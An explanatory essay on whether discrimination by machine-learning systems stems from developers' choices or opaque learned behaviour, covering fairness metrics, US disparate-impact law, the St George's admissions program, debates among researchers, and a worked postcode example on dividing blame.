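# Developer Bias and Opaque Learned Behaviour as Sources of Discrimination in Machine-Learning Systems

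## What a discriminatory output is and how a machine-learning system is made

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, or leaves one group worse off without good reason. Most of the systems in dispute rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Employers use machine learning to sort job applications, banks to decide who gets credit, and public bodies to assess benefit claims or predict crime. When one of these systems discriminates, some critics blame its builders' prejudices or unexamined assumptions. Others blame patterns the model may have learned that its builders did not choose and cannot explain.

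Screening systems are meant to tell people apart, so unequal treatment alone does not make their output discriminatory. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses "differentiation" for neutral sorting and reserves "discrimination" for the objectionable or illegal kind. A discriminatory output is a prediction, decision or text that treats people worse because of a protected attribute (a characteristic on the basis of which discrimination is usually unlawful), or that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. It may lead to someone losing a job or a loan, or it may be text that repeats a stereotype without causing anyone a direct loss.

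### The making of a hiring model

Suppose a retail chain wants software to rank applicants for jobs as cashiers. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes such a project as building two programs. People write the first, the "trainer", and supply its data. The trainer searches records of past employees for whatever best predicts a chosen outcome, and from this it produces the "screener", which gives each new applicant a score. Nobody writes the screener directly. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) identifies seven sources of harm in machine learning, each tied to a particular stage of the work.

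Before training the model, the developers decide what it should predict. The chain wants good cashiers, but no database records how good a cashier is. Kleinberg and colleagues list some stand-ins: how often the till balances, how often the cashier arrives on time, how often customers come back, and total sales. Each would favour different people. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on earlier legal work, uses punctuality as an example. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and late trains will delay them more often, and a model that uses punctuality to measure good work will score them lower even where they do the job better.

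Then the developers collect data, with a row for each past employee and a column for each thing the chain knows about them. They decide which stores and years to include. A sample with too few members of some group produces what Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it did significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from India or Pakistan. The chain's data also has a gap that its present developers did not create, because the chain knows how well people performed only if it hired them.

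Historical bias arises when the world the data describe was unjust, even if the sample is complete and every measurement is correct. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that a program learns from large bodies of text. These embeddings associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. The retail chain's sales records could have the same problem. If women sold less because managers made their working lives miserable, a model trained on accurate records would predict lower sales for women, and the prediction would not show what might happen if the managers changed.

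The next step is choosing the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. Suresh and Guttag use the term measurement bias for cases where the label measures the real outcome poorly, or measures it differently for different groups. For example, a company that inspects one factory more often than another will record more mistakes there, even if the work is equally good. They also describe a man who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. Adding many more women to the data changes nothing, because the problem is in the ratings. More data did help his colleague, whose model missed heart attacks in women because it had been trained on too few female patients. Both problems could be called "biased data", but they needed different fixes, and the term would not have helped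 either person choose one.

The developers also choose which inputs the trainer may use. They can remove the column for sex, but another input that carries information about sex (a proxy) may remain.

People do the least during training. They still choose the type of model and the quantity it should optimise, usually some form of accuracy. The training procedure then determines which inputs matter and how much weight each gets. For example, it will probably give weight to a degree if graduates performed much better in the past, but ignore handedness if left-handed and right-handed employees performed equally well. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the trainer is "in some sense the *opposite* of a black box", because the screener follows mechanically from the outcome, inputs and data that people supplied.

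That argument is sound as far as it goes, but a result can be mechanical without anyone having foreseen it. In learning bias, for example, developers who compress a model to run on less hardware can unintentionally widen the gap in its performance between common and rare kinds of case, because a model with limited capacity retains mostly what is frequent. Another example is aggregation bias, in which developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago found that general-purpose language tools misread them, in some cases classifying a local rapper's lyrics as threats.

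Developers test the model on records that they held back from training. They choose the test records and the measure of success, and a poor choice of either can hide a failure, a problem called evaluation bias. Commercial face-analysis programs performed far worse on dark-skinned women, but good overall scores concealed this because dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test collections.

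The finished screener gives each applicant a score, say between 0 and 1. Training produces the scores, but the chain has to decide what score earns an interview. A lower cutoff lets through more of the applicants who would have done well and more of those who would not, so the chain must choose how to balance the two.

At deployment, store managers may follow the rankings blindly, overrule them, or apply them to a job the developers never had in mind. Suresh and Guttag call a mismatch between intended and actual use "deployment bias". Their example is tools built to predict future crime, which courts may use to help decide the length of a sentence. If the chain later retrains the model on the people it selected, the cutoff it used to select them also affects the new training data.

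### Measuring the gap between groups

Two measures recur in research on these systems. The gap in selection rates compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. With SR for the selection rate, meaning the number selected divided by the number who applied:

selection-rate gap = |SR(men) − SR(women)|

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalised odds, which also takes account of how people turn out. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), the share of applicants who would do well that the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of applicants who would do badly that it selects. A model meets the standard if both rates are the same for every group. Fairlearn, a software library for such tests, turns the standard into a single number by taking the larger of the two gaps:

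equalised odds difference = max( |TPR(men) − TPR(women)|, |FPR(men) − FPR(women)| )

Zero means equal treatment by this measure, and 1 is the maximum. The table below applies the true and false positive rates from a worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) to 100 imaginary men and 100 imaginary women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 50 | 50 |
| … and the model selects | 35 | 20 |
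| Would do badly | 50 | 50 |
| … and the model selects | 10 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 45/100 = 0.45 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 35/50 = 0.70 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 20/50 = 0.40 |

The selection-rate gap of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 looks harmless, but the equalised odds difference is 0.30, the larger of 0.30 and 0.20. The model picks men with some skill but women more or less at random, since a woman who would do well has the same chance of selection as one who would do badly. Hardt and colleagues object to equal selection rates as a test for this reason, and add that the pattern can arise without ill will when developers have little data on one group. They also note that requiring equal selection rates can rule out a perfectly accurate model if the groups differ in the outcome.

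Equalised odds can also miss discrimination. A model that reproduces its labels exactly always scores 0, so one that copied sexist ratings without error would pass.

### Two legal definitions

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination that US law distinguishes, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. It covers both an employer who dislikes working with women and one who relies on accurate statistics about women as a group.

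Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, lets an employer defend such a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the employer still loses if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative.

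The status of disparate impact is unsettled. In an action that Morenoff (2026) dates to 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the long-standing interpretation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional, but the law firm Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* reports that the office proposed to narrow the standard rather than abolish it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House, for review, a plan to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

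Legal and statistical ideas of fairness can conflict. Hardt and colleagues show that developers can reach equalised odds without retraining a model by giving each group its own cutoff. Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, so a chain that repaired the model in the table this way could break the law if a court treated the score as such a test.

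### Three kinds of opacity

People often call machine-learning systems "black boxes", a phrase that covers several situations. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three. A company may keep its system secret, as when a software vendor refuses to tell a rejected cashier what went into the score. The person looking may lack the technical skill to understand the system, as the chain's head of personnel might even with the full code. Or the learned model may be too complex for anyone to follow, because its output depends on a very large number of weights acting together, none of which stands for a reason that a person would recognise.

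Only complexity prevents even the developers from explaining an output. In the secrecy case, the vendor may know why the cashier scored badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading the code will not reveal what a model does, and that investigators have to run it. They argue that investigators can still learn a good deal by inspecting the training data, asking which outcome the developers chose to predict, and changing one fact about an applicant to see whether the score moves. Nobody can rerun a human manager's decision in this way. But the method works only if someone has stored the model and its data, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly with systems that retrain constantly, such as online advertising.

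### How language models differ

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is made differently. Its developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The label is the next piece of the text, so nobody has to define a good cashier or record how one performed. People choose and filter the sources, but training determines nearly everything else about the model, including any associations between groups and traits that it picks up from the text.

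In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for getting tasks right. They choose what to reward and whose judgements to use, but they do not decide how the model will behave in each situation that their examples leave out.

The user then gives the model instructions. An employer who wants to rank résumés can write a paragraph describing the job and paste in the applications, without training anything. The employer's wording is also a design choice, and it may matter as much as the choice of label did for the retail chain. The people who wrote the instructions, the people who ran the post-training and the people who chose the original text may work for different companies and never speak to each other. Kleinberg and colleagues confined their argument to screening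 models trained on past cases and wrote that other kinds of algorithm would need their own analysis.

### Prejudice, unexamined choice and learned behaviour

Suppose the chain's model gives low scores to applicants who live far from the store, many of whom have an immigrant background. A developer may have chosen punctuality as the outcome out of prejudice, to keep immigrants out, or without examining the choice, because clock-in times were easy to export. Both are developer bias, though only the prejudiced developer meant any harm. Now suppose instead that the developers never thought about punctuality and trained the model on managers' ratings. The managers had marked down latecomers, and the model learned to penalise distance. That penalty is learned behaviour, a regularity that came from training and that nobody wrote in.

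An applicant could get the same score in all three cases, and the fairness measures could also be the same. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no test using only predictions, outcomes and group membership can distinguish between certain systems that work quite differently and that people might judge differently.

The categories also overlap, since someone chose to use the managers' ratings. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that such discrimination is almost always an unintended, emergent property of an algorithm's use, not a conscious choice by its programmers. Kleinberg and colleagues see the danger in the people who build the system and the choices they make. The two positions are closer than they sound, because people can make choices unconsciously. To distinguish an unexamined choice from a pattern that no reasonable choice would have prevented,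 an investigator has to know what else the developers could have done and what the model would have learned as a result.

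## The history of the dispute over who or what is to blame

People argued over who was to blame for discriminatory software before most of it learned from data. In one well-documented early case, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote an admissions program to reproduce his colleagues' decisions.

### St George's and its admissions program

In the 1970s the school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how the assessors chose applicants and wrote a program to mimic them, mainly to save time but also in the hope of treating applicants consistently. In 1979 the school put each application through both the program and the human panel, and the two agreed 90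 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law, found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

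A senior lecturer at the school discovered the scoring by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering an application, and asking him to mark the applicant as male and Caucasian. The program gave a score of 19. With the same applicant marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the white man would have been interviewed and the other applicant rejected. The 18-point difference matches the commission's figures of 15 and three. Researchers now call this kind of test, which submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, a paired audit.

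Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the commission, which published its finding that the school had discriminated in February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

Franglen wrote the program, but he fitted its rules to the panel's choices. When Collier confronted him, he replied, "It used to be worse." *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, concluded that the program was "not introducing new bias" and had only reproduced the selectors' own. A programmer with no prejudice could have arrived at similar penalties by accepting the same goal of matching the panel. Franglen's decisive design choice was to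 treat the panel's past decisions as correct, much as a developer does today when choosing a label.

The program was simple enough to understand. The commission could state its penalties in points, and Evans could see their effect on his screen. People in the school lacked that knowledge for reasons other than complexity. Collier writes that Evans raised concerns in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep them confidential. The dean told Collier that he would not understand the program. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff who reviewed the program noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but that Franglen assured them the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference.

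Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school later said it had no idea the program took account of race. That is hard to reconcile with Evans's complaint, although many individuals may not have known. Lowry and Macpherson relay the commission's criticism that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias.

The school's enrolment figures did not reveal what had happened at the screening stage. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11% of Caucasians, had come through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results. Many had earned the grades after missing out on an earlier offer.

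### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a general classification of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes random faults and systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly.

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three origins of bias. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and practices that predate the system, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. Airline booking systems, for example, could show only a few flights on each screen, which favoured whichever airline was ranked first. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.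 A cash machine with only written instructions will exclude people in a district where many cannot read.

St George's is a case of preexisting bias. But that category covers both the prejudice of an individual designer and the habits of a whole institution, so the commission could not have used it to decide whether to investigate Franglen or the panel. Machine learning has made the categories harder to apply, because a model may learn an old association from its data and then amplify it for a technical reason, such as compression.

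*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* places Friedman's work in a 1990s effort to make designers consider human values throughout a project. The classification suited that effort because it gave designers something to check before and during a system's development, and after people had begun to use it.

### The developers' identity

In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in The New York Times. She objected to the money and attention going to fears that machines would one day surpass humanity, when software was already discriminating at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the people debating superintelligence most loudly were affluent white men, for whom it was perhaps the biggest threat, while others already faced more immediate threats.

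The title of Crawford's essay blames a type of person, but her explanations are more varied. One of her examples was Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. According to a partial repost of the New York Times essay, she called such failures "fundamentally a data problem" and added that engineers often choose the images systems learn from. She blamed secrecy in the case of a program that predicted reoffending, because nobody outside the company could tell why its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants. The legal scholar Anupam Chander soon disputed the emphasis on secret code and pointed to discrimination in the world the data comes from.

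In *When the robot doesn’t see dark skin* (The New York Times, 2018), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini recalled that face-detection software could not find her face during a college project, so she used her white roommate's face instead. Later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she wore a white mask for the same reason. She attributed such failures to the "priorities and prejudices", conscious or not, of the people who design AI.

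Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the problem systematically in *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of dark-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of light-skinned men.

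The audit measured the products' performance and could not show whether the training data, the developers or both caused the errors. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, gives a better indication of the cause. All three companies had released new versions within months, and their error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31% and 22.5%. The companies are unlikely to have transformed their workforces in that time. They could evidently have reduced the errors earlier, which suggests that they had not looked for them or had not thought them important.

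In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Most algorithms falsely matched East Asian faces more often than white ones, but several developed in China did not. The difference could reflect who the developers were, but developers in China probably also had more photographs of East Asian people to train on.

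The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, made the fullest case for looking at the workforce. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argued that discrimination within technology companies and discrimination by their products were "two versions of the same problem". Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black people made up 2.5% of Google's whole workforce. Gebru recalled being one of six black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016.

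The strongest argument for a link between developers and discrimination is that people tend to test a product on themselves and their colleagues, and move on if it works. A team whose members all resemble one another will therefore miss failures that harm only other people, even if nobody on the team is prejudiced. In *I accidentally created a racist A.I. algorithm in 1998*, the computer scientist MacCormick (2023) admits that he unintentionally built a racially biased system. He suggests that sociological theories of privilege help explain how educated, well-meaning scientists do this.

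One of West and colleagues' examples shows both the appeal and the limits of the argument. Only 7% of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 photographs, were black. The images came from news media of the early 2000s, which mostly pictured famous or powerful white men. The imbalance therefore began with editors and the society they covered, but a more diverse research community might have noticed it sooner.

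Workforce statistics and examples of biased products cannot show that one caused the other, especially when the large companies all have similar workforces. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether developers' demographics matter. The argument also assumes that whoever notices a problem can get it fixed, but Evans noticed the problem at St George's two years before anyone stopped it. West and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They asked whether a more diverse staff would necessarily solve the deeper problems, and warned against merely diversifying "the privileged class of technical workers". West later told CNBC, in a remark that the AI Now Institute reproduces, that algorithmic discrimination was about much more than biased engineers or even biased datasets.

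This account supported demands for fairer hiring and pay, and strengthened other disciplines' claim to a say in how companies build AI. West and colleagues recommended bringing a wider range of expertise into research on bias. Crawford told The Wall Street Journal that the designers were in some ways "the least well-trained to think about the problems". Whittaker and Crawford also had positions at Google and Microsoft, two of the companies they criticised, and Melinda Gates's firm Pivotal Ventures supported the work. Blaming developers can also serve quite different political aims, as a 2025 US executive order against ideological bias in AI showed.

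### LeCun, Gebru and Hooker

In June 2020, Twitter users were trying out PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a heavily pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that another model can generate for one that would resemble the pixelated photograph if shrunk to the same size. It cannot recover the missing detail. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced an image of a white man's face.

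Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He wrote that the face generator had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing and that scholars had tried many times to explain what was wrong with it. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote. LeCun answered that he had not done so and was describing the cause in this case. He also wrote that engineers needed to worry about bias more than researchers did, because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper.

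LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why the faces came out white, while Gebru was objecting to an account of harm that left out the people who decide what to build and release. LeCun's explanation was plausible but incomplete. The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied results from the same generator by starting the search from different random points, so the search procedure mattered as well as the data. LeCun's Senegal example also involves a design choice, since somebody has to decide which photographs to use.

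In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argued that two models trained on the same data can differ in how much harm they do, because design choices affect how well a model handles rare cases. She pointed to compression and to privacy methods that limit how much a model can retain about any single example. Either can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while increasing errors for small groups.

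Developers often cannot collect balanced data for every group, since doing so is expensive and many records do not include protected attributes. If design also affects the outcome, as Hooker argued, they can adjust the design instead. Hooker also thought that blaming the data let the people who design and train models avoid responsibility for their own choices. Her examples show that a model does not passively reflect its data, though the data still matter because compression does this kind of damage only where some cases are already rare.

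### Discrimination as the dominant frame

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, has since questioned why so much of the debate concerns discrimination, a frame that he says "has come to dominate" research and campaigning on automated decisions (*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, 2025). His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, it would still be open to question whether the state should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, but a comparison between groups would not raise that question.

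He explains the frame's success by what it offered to different people:

- Computer scientists and statisticians could work on a clean mathematical problem and set aside the organisation that used the software.
- Legal scholars had new puzzles to solve under established laws.
- Journalists could report a wrong that readers recognised immediately.
- Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality could draw new attention to old injustices.
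- Supporters of redistribution could present it as a technical correction or as enforcement of existing law, and so avoid an open political fight.
- Companies found talk of fairness less threatening than demands for systemic reform, and could respond with technical adjustments and statements of principle.

In *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, Ochigame (2020) describes a "corporate-sponsored field" whose members want to redefine fairness mathematically ahead of regulation or in place of it. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an objection that the term "algorithmic bias" can make harms look like accidental side effects for which nobody is responsible.

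Narayanan writes as a former insider and admits that he is generalizing, so his list is better read as an informed interpretation than as a finding about motives. His evidence from hiring is more concrete. Software vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists testing one video-interview tool got a much higher score for the same recording after adding a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could treat men and women equally without helping employers choose good workers.

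Narayanan may overstate how far the frame excluded other concerns. West and colleagues had already written in 2019 that AI systems can perpetuate inequality "even when working as intended", and had asked whether some should exist at all. Narayanan himself acknowledges plenty of work outside the frame, and he credits the fairness movement with the public pressure that led companies to fix or abandon some discriminatory systems.

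Narayanan's argument also covers disparities that can arise without a prejudiced developer or an inexplicable model. In 2016 Amazon used data to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said that it had considered only efficiency and cost. Journalists found that a black resident's chance of living in a qualifying neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan suspects that the decisions reflected segregation, income differences and past shopping patterns, which even a simple, fully public formula could have picked up. He thinks that no mathematical definition of fairness can settle how much of that history Amazon should have to correct, and that the question belongs to democratic politics.

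## Theory: discrimination without intent, and whether opacity is a cause

Narayanan suspected that even a simple, public formula could have produced Amazon's unequal delivery map. An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this could happen and why people struggle to divide the blame.

### A model that receives only a postcode

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a training course, and 500 in each group are qualified. Human reviewers, who used to make the decisions, approved every qualified A, only 60% of qualified Bs, and nobody who was unqualified, so their records show approval rates of 50% for As and 30% for Bs. The city is segregated, with 90% of As living in the north and 90% of Bs in the south. Within each group, qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to live in the north.

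The developers train a model to predict whether the reviewers would have approved an applicant. They give it only the postcode, so the most it can learn is the past approval rate in each district:

north = (900 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 0.48

south = (100 × 0.50 + 900 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 0.32

The model consists of only those two numbers. The developers set a cutoff of 0.40, which admits everyone from the north and nobody from the south. The course accepts 90% of As and 10% of Bs, a gap of 80 percentage points.

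This can happen even if nobody on the development team dislikes Bs. The reviewers turned away qualified Bs, for whatever reason. The developers then chose past approvals as the label, postcode as the input and 0.40 as the cutoff, perhaps without examining any of these choices. The low score for southerners is learned behaviour and doesn't reflect a difference in merit, since half of the applicants from each district are qualified.

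The gap is also a poor measure of the reviewers' prejudice. Their approval rates differed by 20 points and the model's scores differ by 16, but the cutoff turns that modest difference in scores into approval or rejection. If the reviewers had approved 98% of qualified Bs, the scores would have been 0.499 and 0.491, and a cutoff between them would still have produced an 80-point gap.

Suppose the developers replace the cutoff with a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a place equals their score. The gap then shrinks to 12.8 points, because As get in 46.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.32) and Bs 33.6% of the time. If the developers instead corrected the labels so that every qualified applicant was recorded as approved, both districts would score 0.50, and the gap would vanish under either the cutoff or the lottery.

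| Gap between A and B | Reviewers' labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.40 | 80 points | 0 |
| Lottery weighted by score | 12.8 points | 0 |

With corrected labels, the cutoff admits everyone. This outcome is equal, but it doesn't help a course with limited places decide whom to admit. The model can no longer rank applicants because postcode never contained any information about who was qualified.

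### What share is the developer's fault?

Correcting the labels alone removes all 80 points of the gap, and replacing the cutoff with a lottery alone removes 67.2. These effects add up to 147.2 points, far more than the gap itself, because the cutoff does harm only when the labels have given the districts different scores. Whichever repair comes first therefore accounts for most of the reduction. If the developers introduce the lottery first, it removes 67.2 points and correcting the labels removes the other 12.8. If they correct the labels first, the gap is already closed and the lottery removes nothing more.

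One solution is to average over the two orders, which assigns 46.4 points to the labels and 33.6 to the cutoff. These shares, which game theorists call Shapley values, add up to 80, but they depend on which causes someone chose to list. Dropping the postcode would also have removed the whole gap, since every applicant would have had the same score. With the postcode as a third cause, the same method assigns 28.8 points each to the labels and the postcode and 22.4 to the cutoff. The developers chose both the postcode and the cutoff, so listing the postcode raises their share from 33.6 points to 51.2, although nothing about the system or its history has changed.

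The labels also belong partly to each side. The reviewers made the biased decisions, but the developers decided to treat those decisions as correct, as Franglen did at St George's. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. A well-designed mechanism is supposed to compensate for its surroundings, so an investigator cannot cleanly separate the effects of the design from those of its surroundings.

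"What share is the developer's fault?" may therefore have no single answer. A narrower question can have one if we specify who would have acted differently and what would have stayed the same. If the developers had used the lottery with the same labels, 336 Bs would have got in instead of 100. If someone had already corrected the labels, changing the cutoff to a lottery would have made no difference to the gap. The developers could also have closed the gap without the reviewers' help by dropping the postcode, but then they would have had no ranking at all.

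Kroll wants investigators to ask designers which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and whether the bad outcome would have occurred under every alternative. Researchers can make the same comparisons with real data, and they have measured how much a cutoff matters in practice.

### What a proxy carries

In the example, postcode is a proxy for group membership that predicts an applicant's group correctly 90% of the time. That accuracy is plausible. *The Racist Algorithm?* (Chander, 2017) cites research in which a model used people's Facebook "likes" to tell black from white Americans with 95% accuracy, and men from women with 93%. Computer scientists use the term "redundant encoding" for a protected attribute that other data also reveal.

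Removing the attribute itself therefore achieves little. The postcode model's data never included group membership. Removing the proxy can work, and Chander mentions a company that left applicants' home addresses out of its hiring algorithm because neighbourhoods differ in racial composition. But if the course's application form also asked for the applicant's school, and the schools were as segregated as the districts, a new model could learn the same pattern from the school.

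A proxy also misclassifies people. The model rejects the 100 As who live in the south along with their neighbours, and accepts the 100 Bs who live in the north. The rule "accept As, reject Bs" would match 90% of the model's decisions, but it would misdescribe how the model works.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) warns about summaries of this sort. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match a model's predictions well even if the model never used race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it inferred from its own statistical model that COMPAS depended on race. Her objection is about how COMPAS works, so it does not address ProPublica's separate finding about who suffered from the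 errors. Similarly, the rejected Bs in the example have lost their places however one describes the model.

### Chander's objection to the black-box account

Discrimination does not require opacity. The postcode model is completely transparent, and it still rejects 90% of Bs.

Chander made the general argument in a review of *The Black Box Society*, in which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had warned about secret algorithms in finance, search and employment. Chander thought the image of a black box led to a misdiagnosis because it suggests that someone has hidden something in the code and that opening the box will reveal it. He expected discriminatory results to come mostly from the data that algorithms learn from and operate on, because those data come from a world full of past and present discrimination. Publishing a neutral-looking formula might even help its owner, who could point out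 that it never mentions race.

His review also gives a real example of a public rulebook with unequal effects. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges, partly out of concern that judges with wide discretion were treating minorities more harshly. Anyone can read the guidelines, which run to some 600 pages. They punished offences involving crack cocaine, which was more popular among African American users, much more severely than offences involving powder cocaine, which was more popular among white users.

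Chander gives reasons to doubt that programmers often write their prejudices into software. Programmers have to spell out and document each instruction, which leaves less room for unconscious bias than a quick human judgement does. Deliberate discrimination would usually need the cooperation of colleagues who review the code, and it would leave evidence that could be used at trial. These are good reasons to expect few openly racist rules, but they apply poorly to models that learn their rules from data. The postcode developers could document every line of their code without noticing that they had copied the reviewers' bias. Even written rules can go uncorrected, as the explicit penalties at St George's did for years.

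He proposes that investigators examine a system's inputs and outputs, and that its owners redesign it or stop relying on it if the results are systematically worse for one group. This avoids the problem of dividing blame. He compares the remedy to affirmative action, which tries to correct discrimination "regardless of its source". For the postcode model, the comparison of 90% with 10% would be enough to require action.

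The choice of repair still depends on the cause. A lottery would reduce the gap to 12.8 points but leave the biased records in place for the next model. An output test also requires knowing which applicants are Bs, and organisations often do not collect that information. Chander notes that opponents of affirmative action have tried to stop governments from collecting it.

### How secrecy prolongs discrimination

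If the organisation keeps its two numbers secret, the model still makes the same decisions, so secrecy does not create the gap. But a rejected southerner sees only a refusal and has no reason to suspect the postcode.

Delaying a repair harms more people. In each round the model accepts 450 qualified As and 50 qualified Bs. If publication would have led to a repair after the first round, but secrecy delays it until after the fifth, another 1,600 qualified Bs miss places they would have won at the As' acceptance rate. Secrecy is therefore one of the causes of the discrimination in the later rounds, though not in the first.

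Opacity can also have an effect before anyone builds a model. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, argues that oversight encourages good decisions as well as exposing bad ones. Developers who expect an outsider to examine their labels have a reason to check them first. If they expect nobody to look, they may not check them, and opacity then contributes to the original labelling error.

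Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, develop this argument about incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and knows more. They treat organisations that make decisions about jobs, credit or housing as agents of the public, because the law requires them to respect public values such as equal treatment. The organisation pays for better data and more careful design, while much of the harm from a bad decision falls on the applicant, so the organisation has reason to spend too little on quality and to hide the result.

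Their main subject is deliberate opacity, which organisations usually defend by saying that applicants would game a published system or that competitors would steal it. They accept that both can happen, but only in limited circumstances. Gaming requires a weak proxy and a characteristic that applicants can change easily without becoming better qualified. Nobody can game an organisation's choice of training data or its error rates for each group, so the organisation could usually disclose those safely.

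The postcode model meets all the conditions for gaming. A southerner could give a friend's northern address, which is free and doesn't change their ability. But half of the people who did this would be qualified applicants escaping an unjustified rejection, which Cofone and Strandburg would count as correcting an error. The fear of gaming is justified here mainly because the model is so bad, and secrecy would also hide how bad it is.

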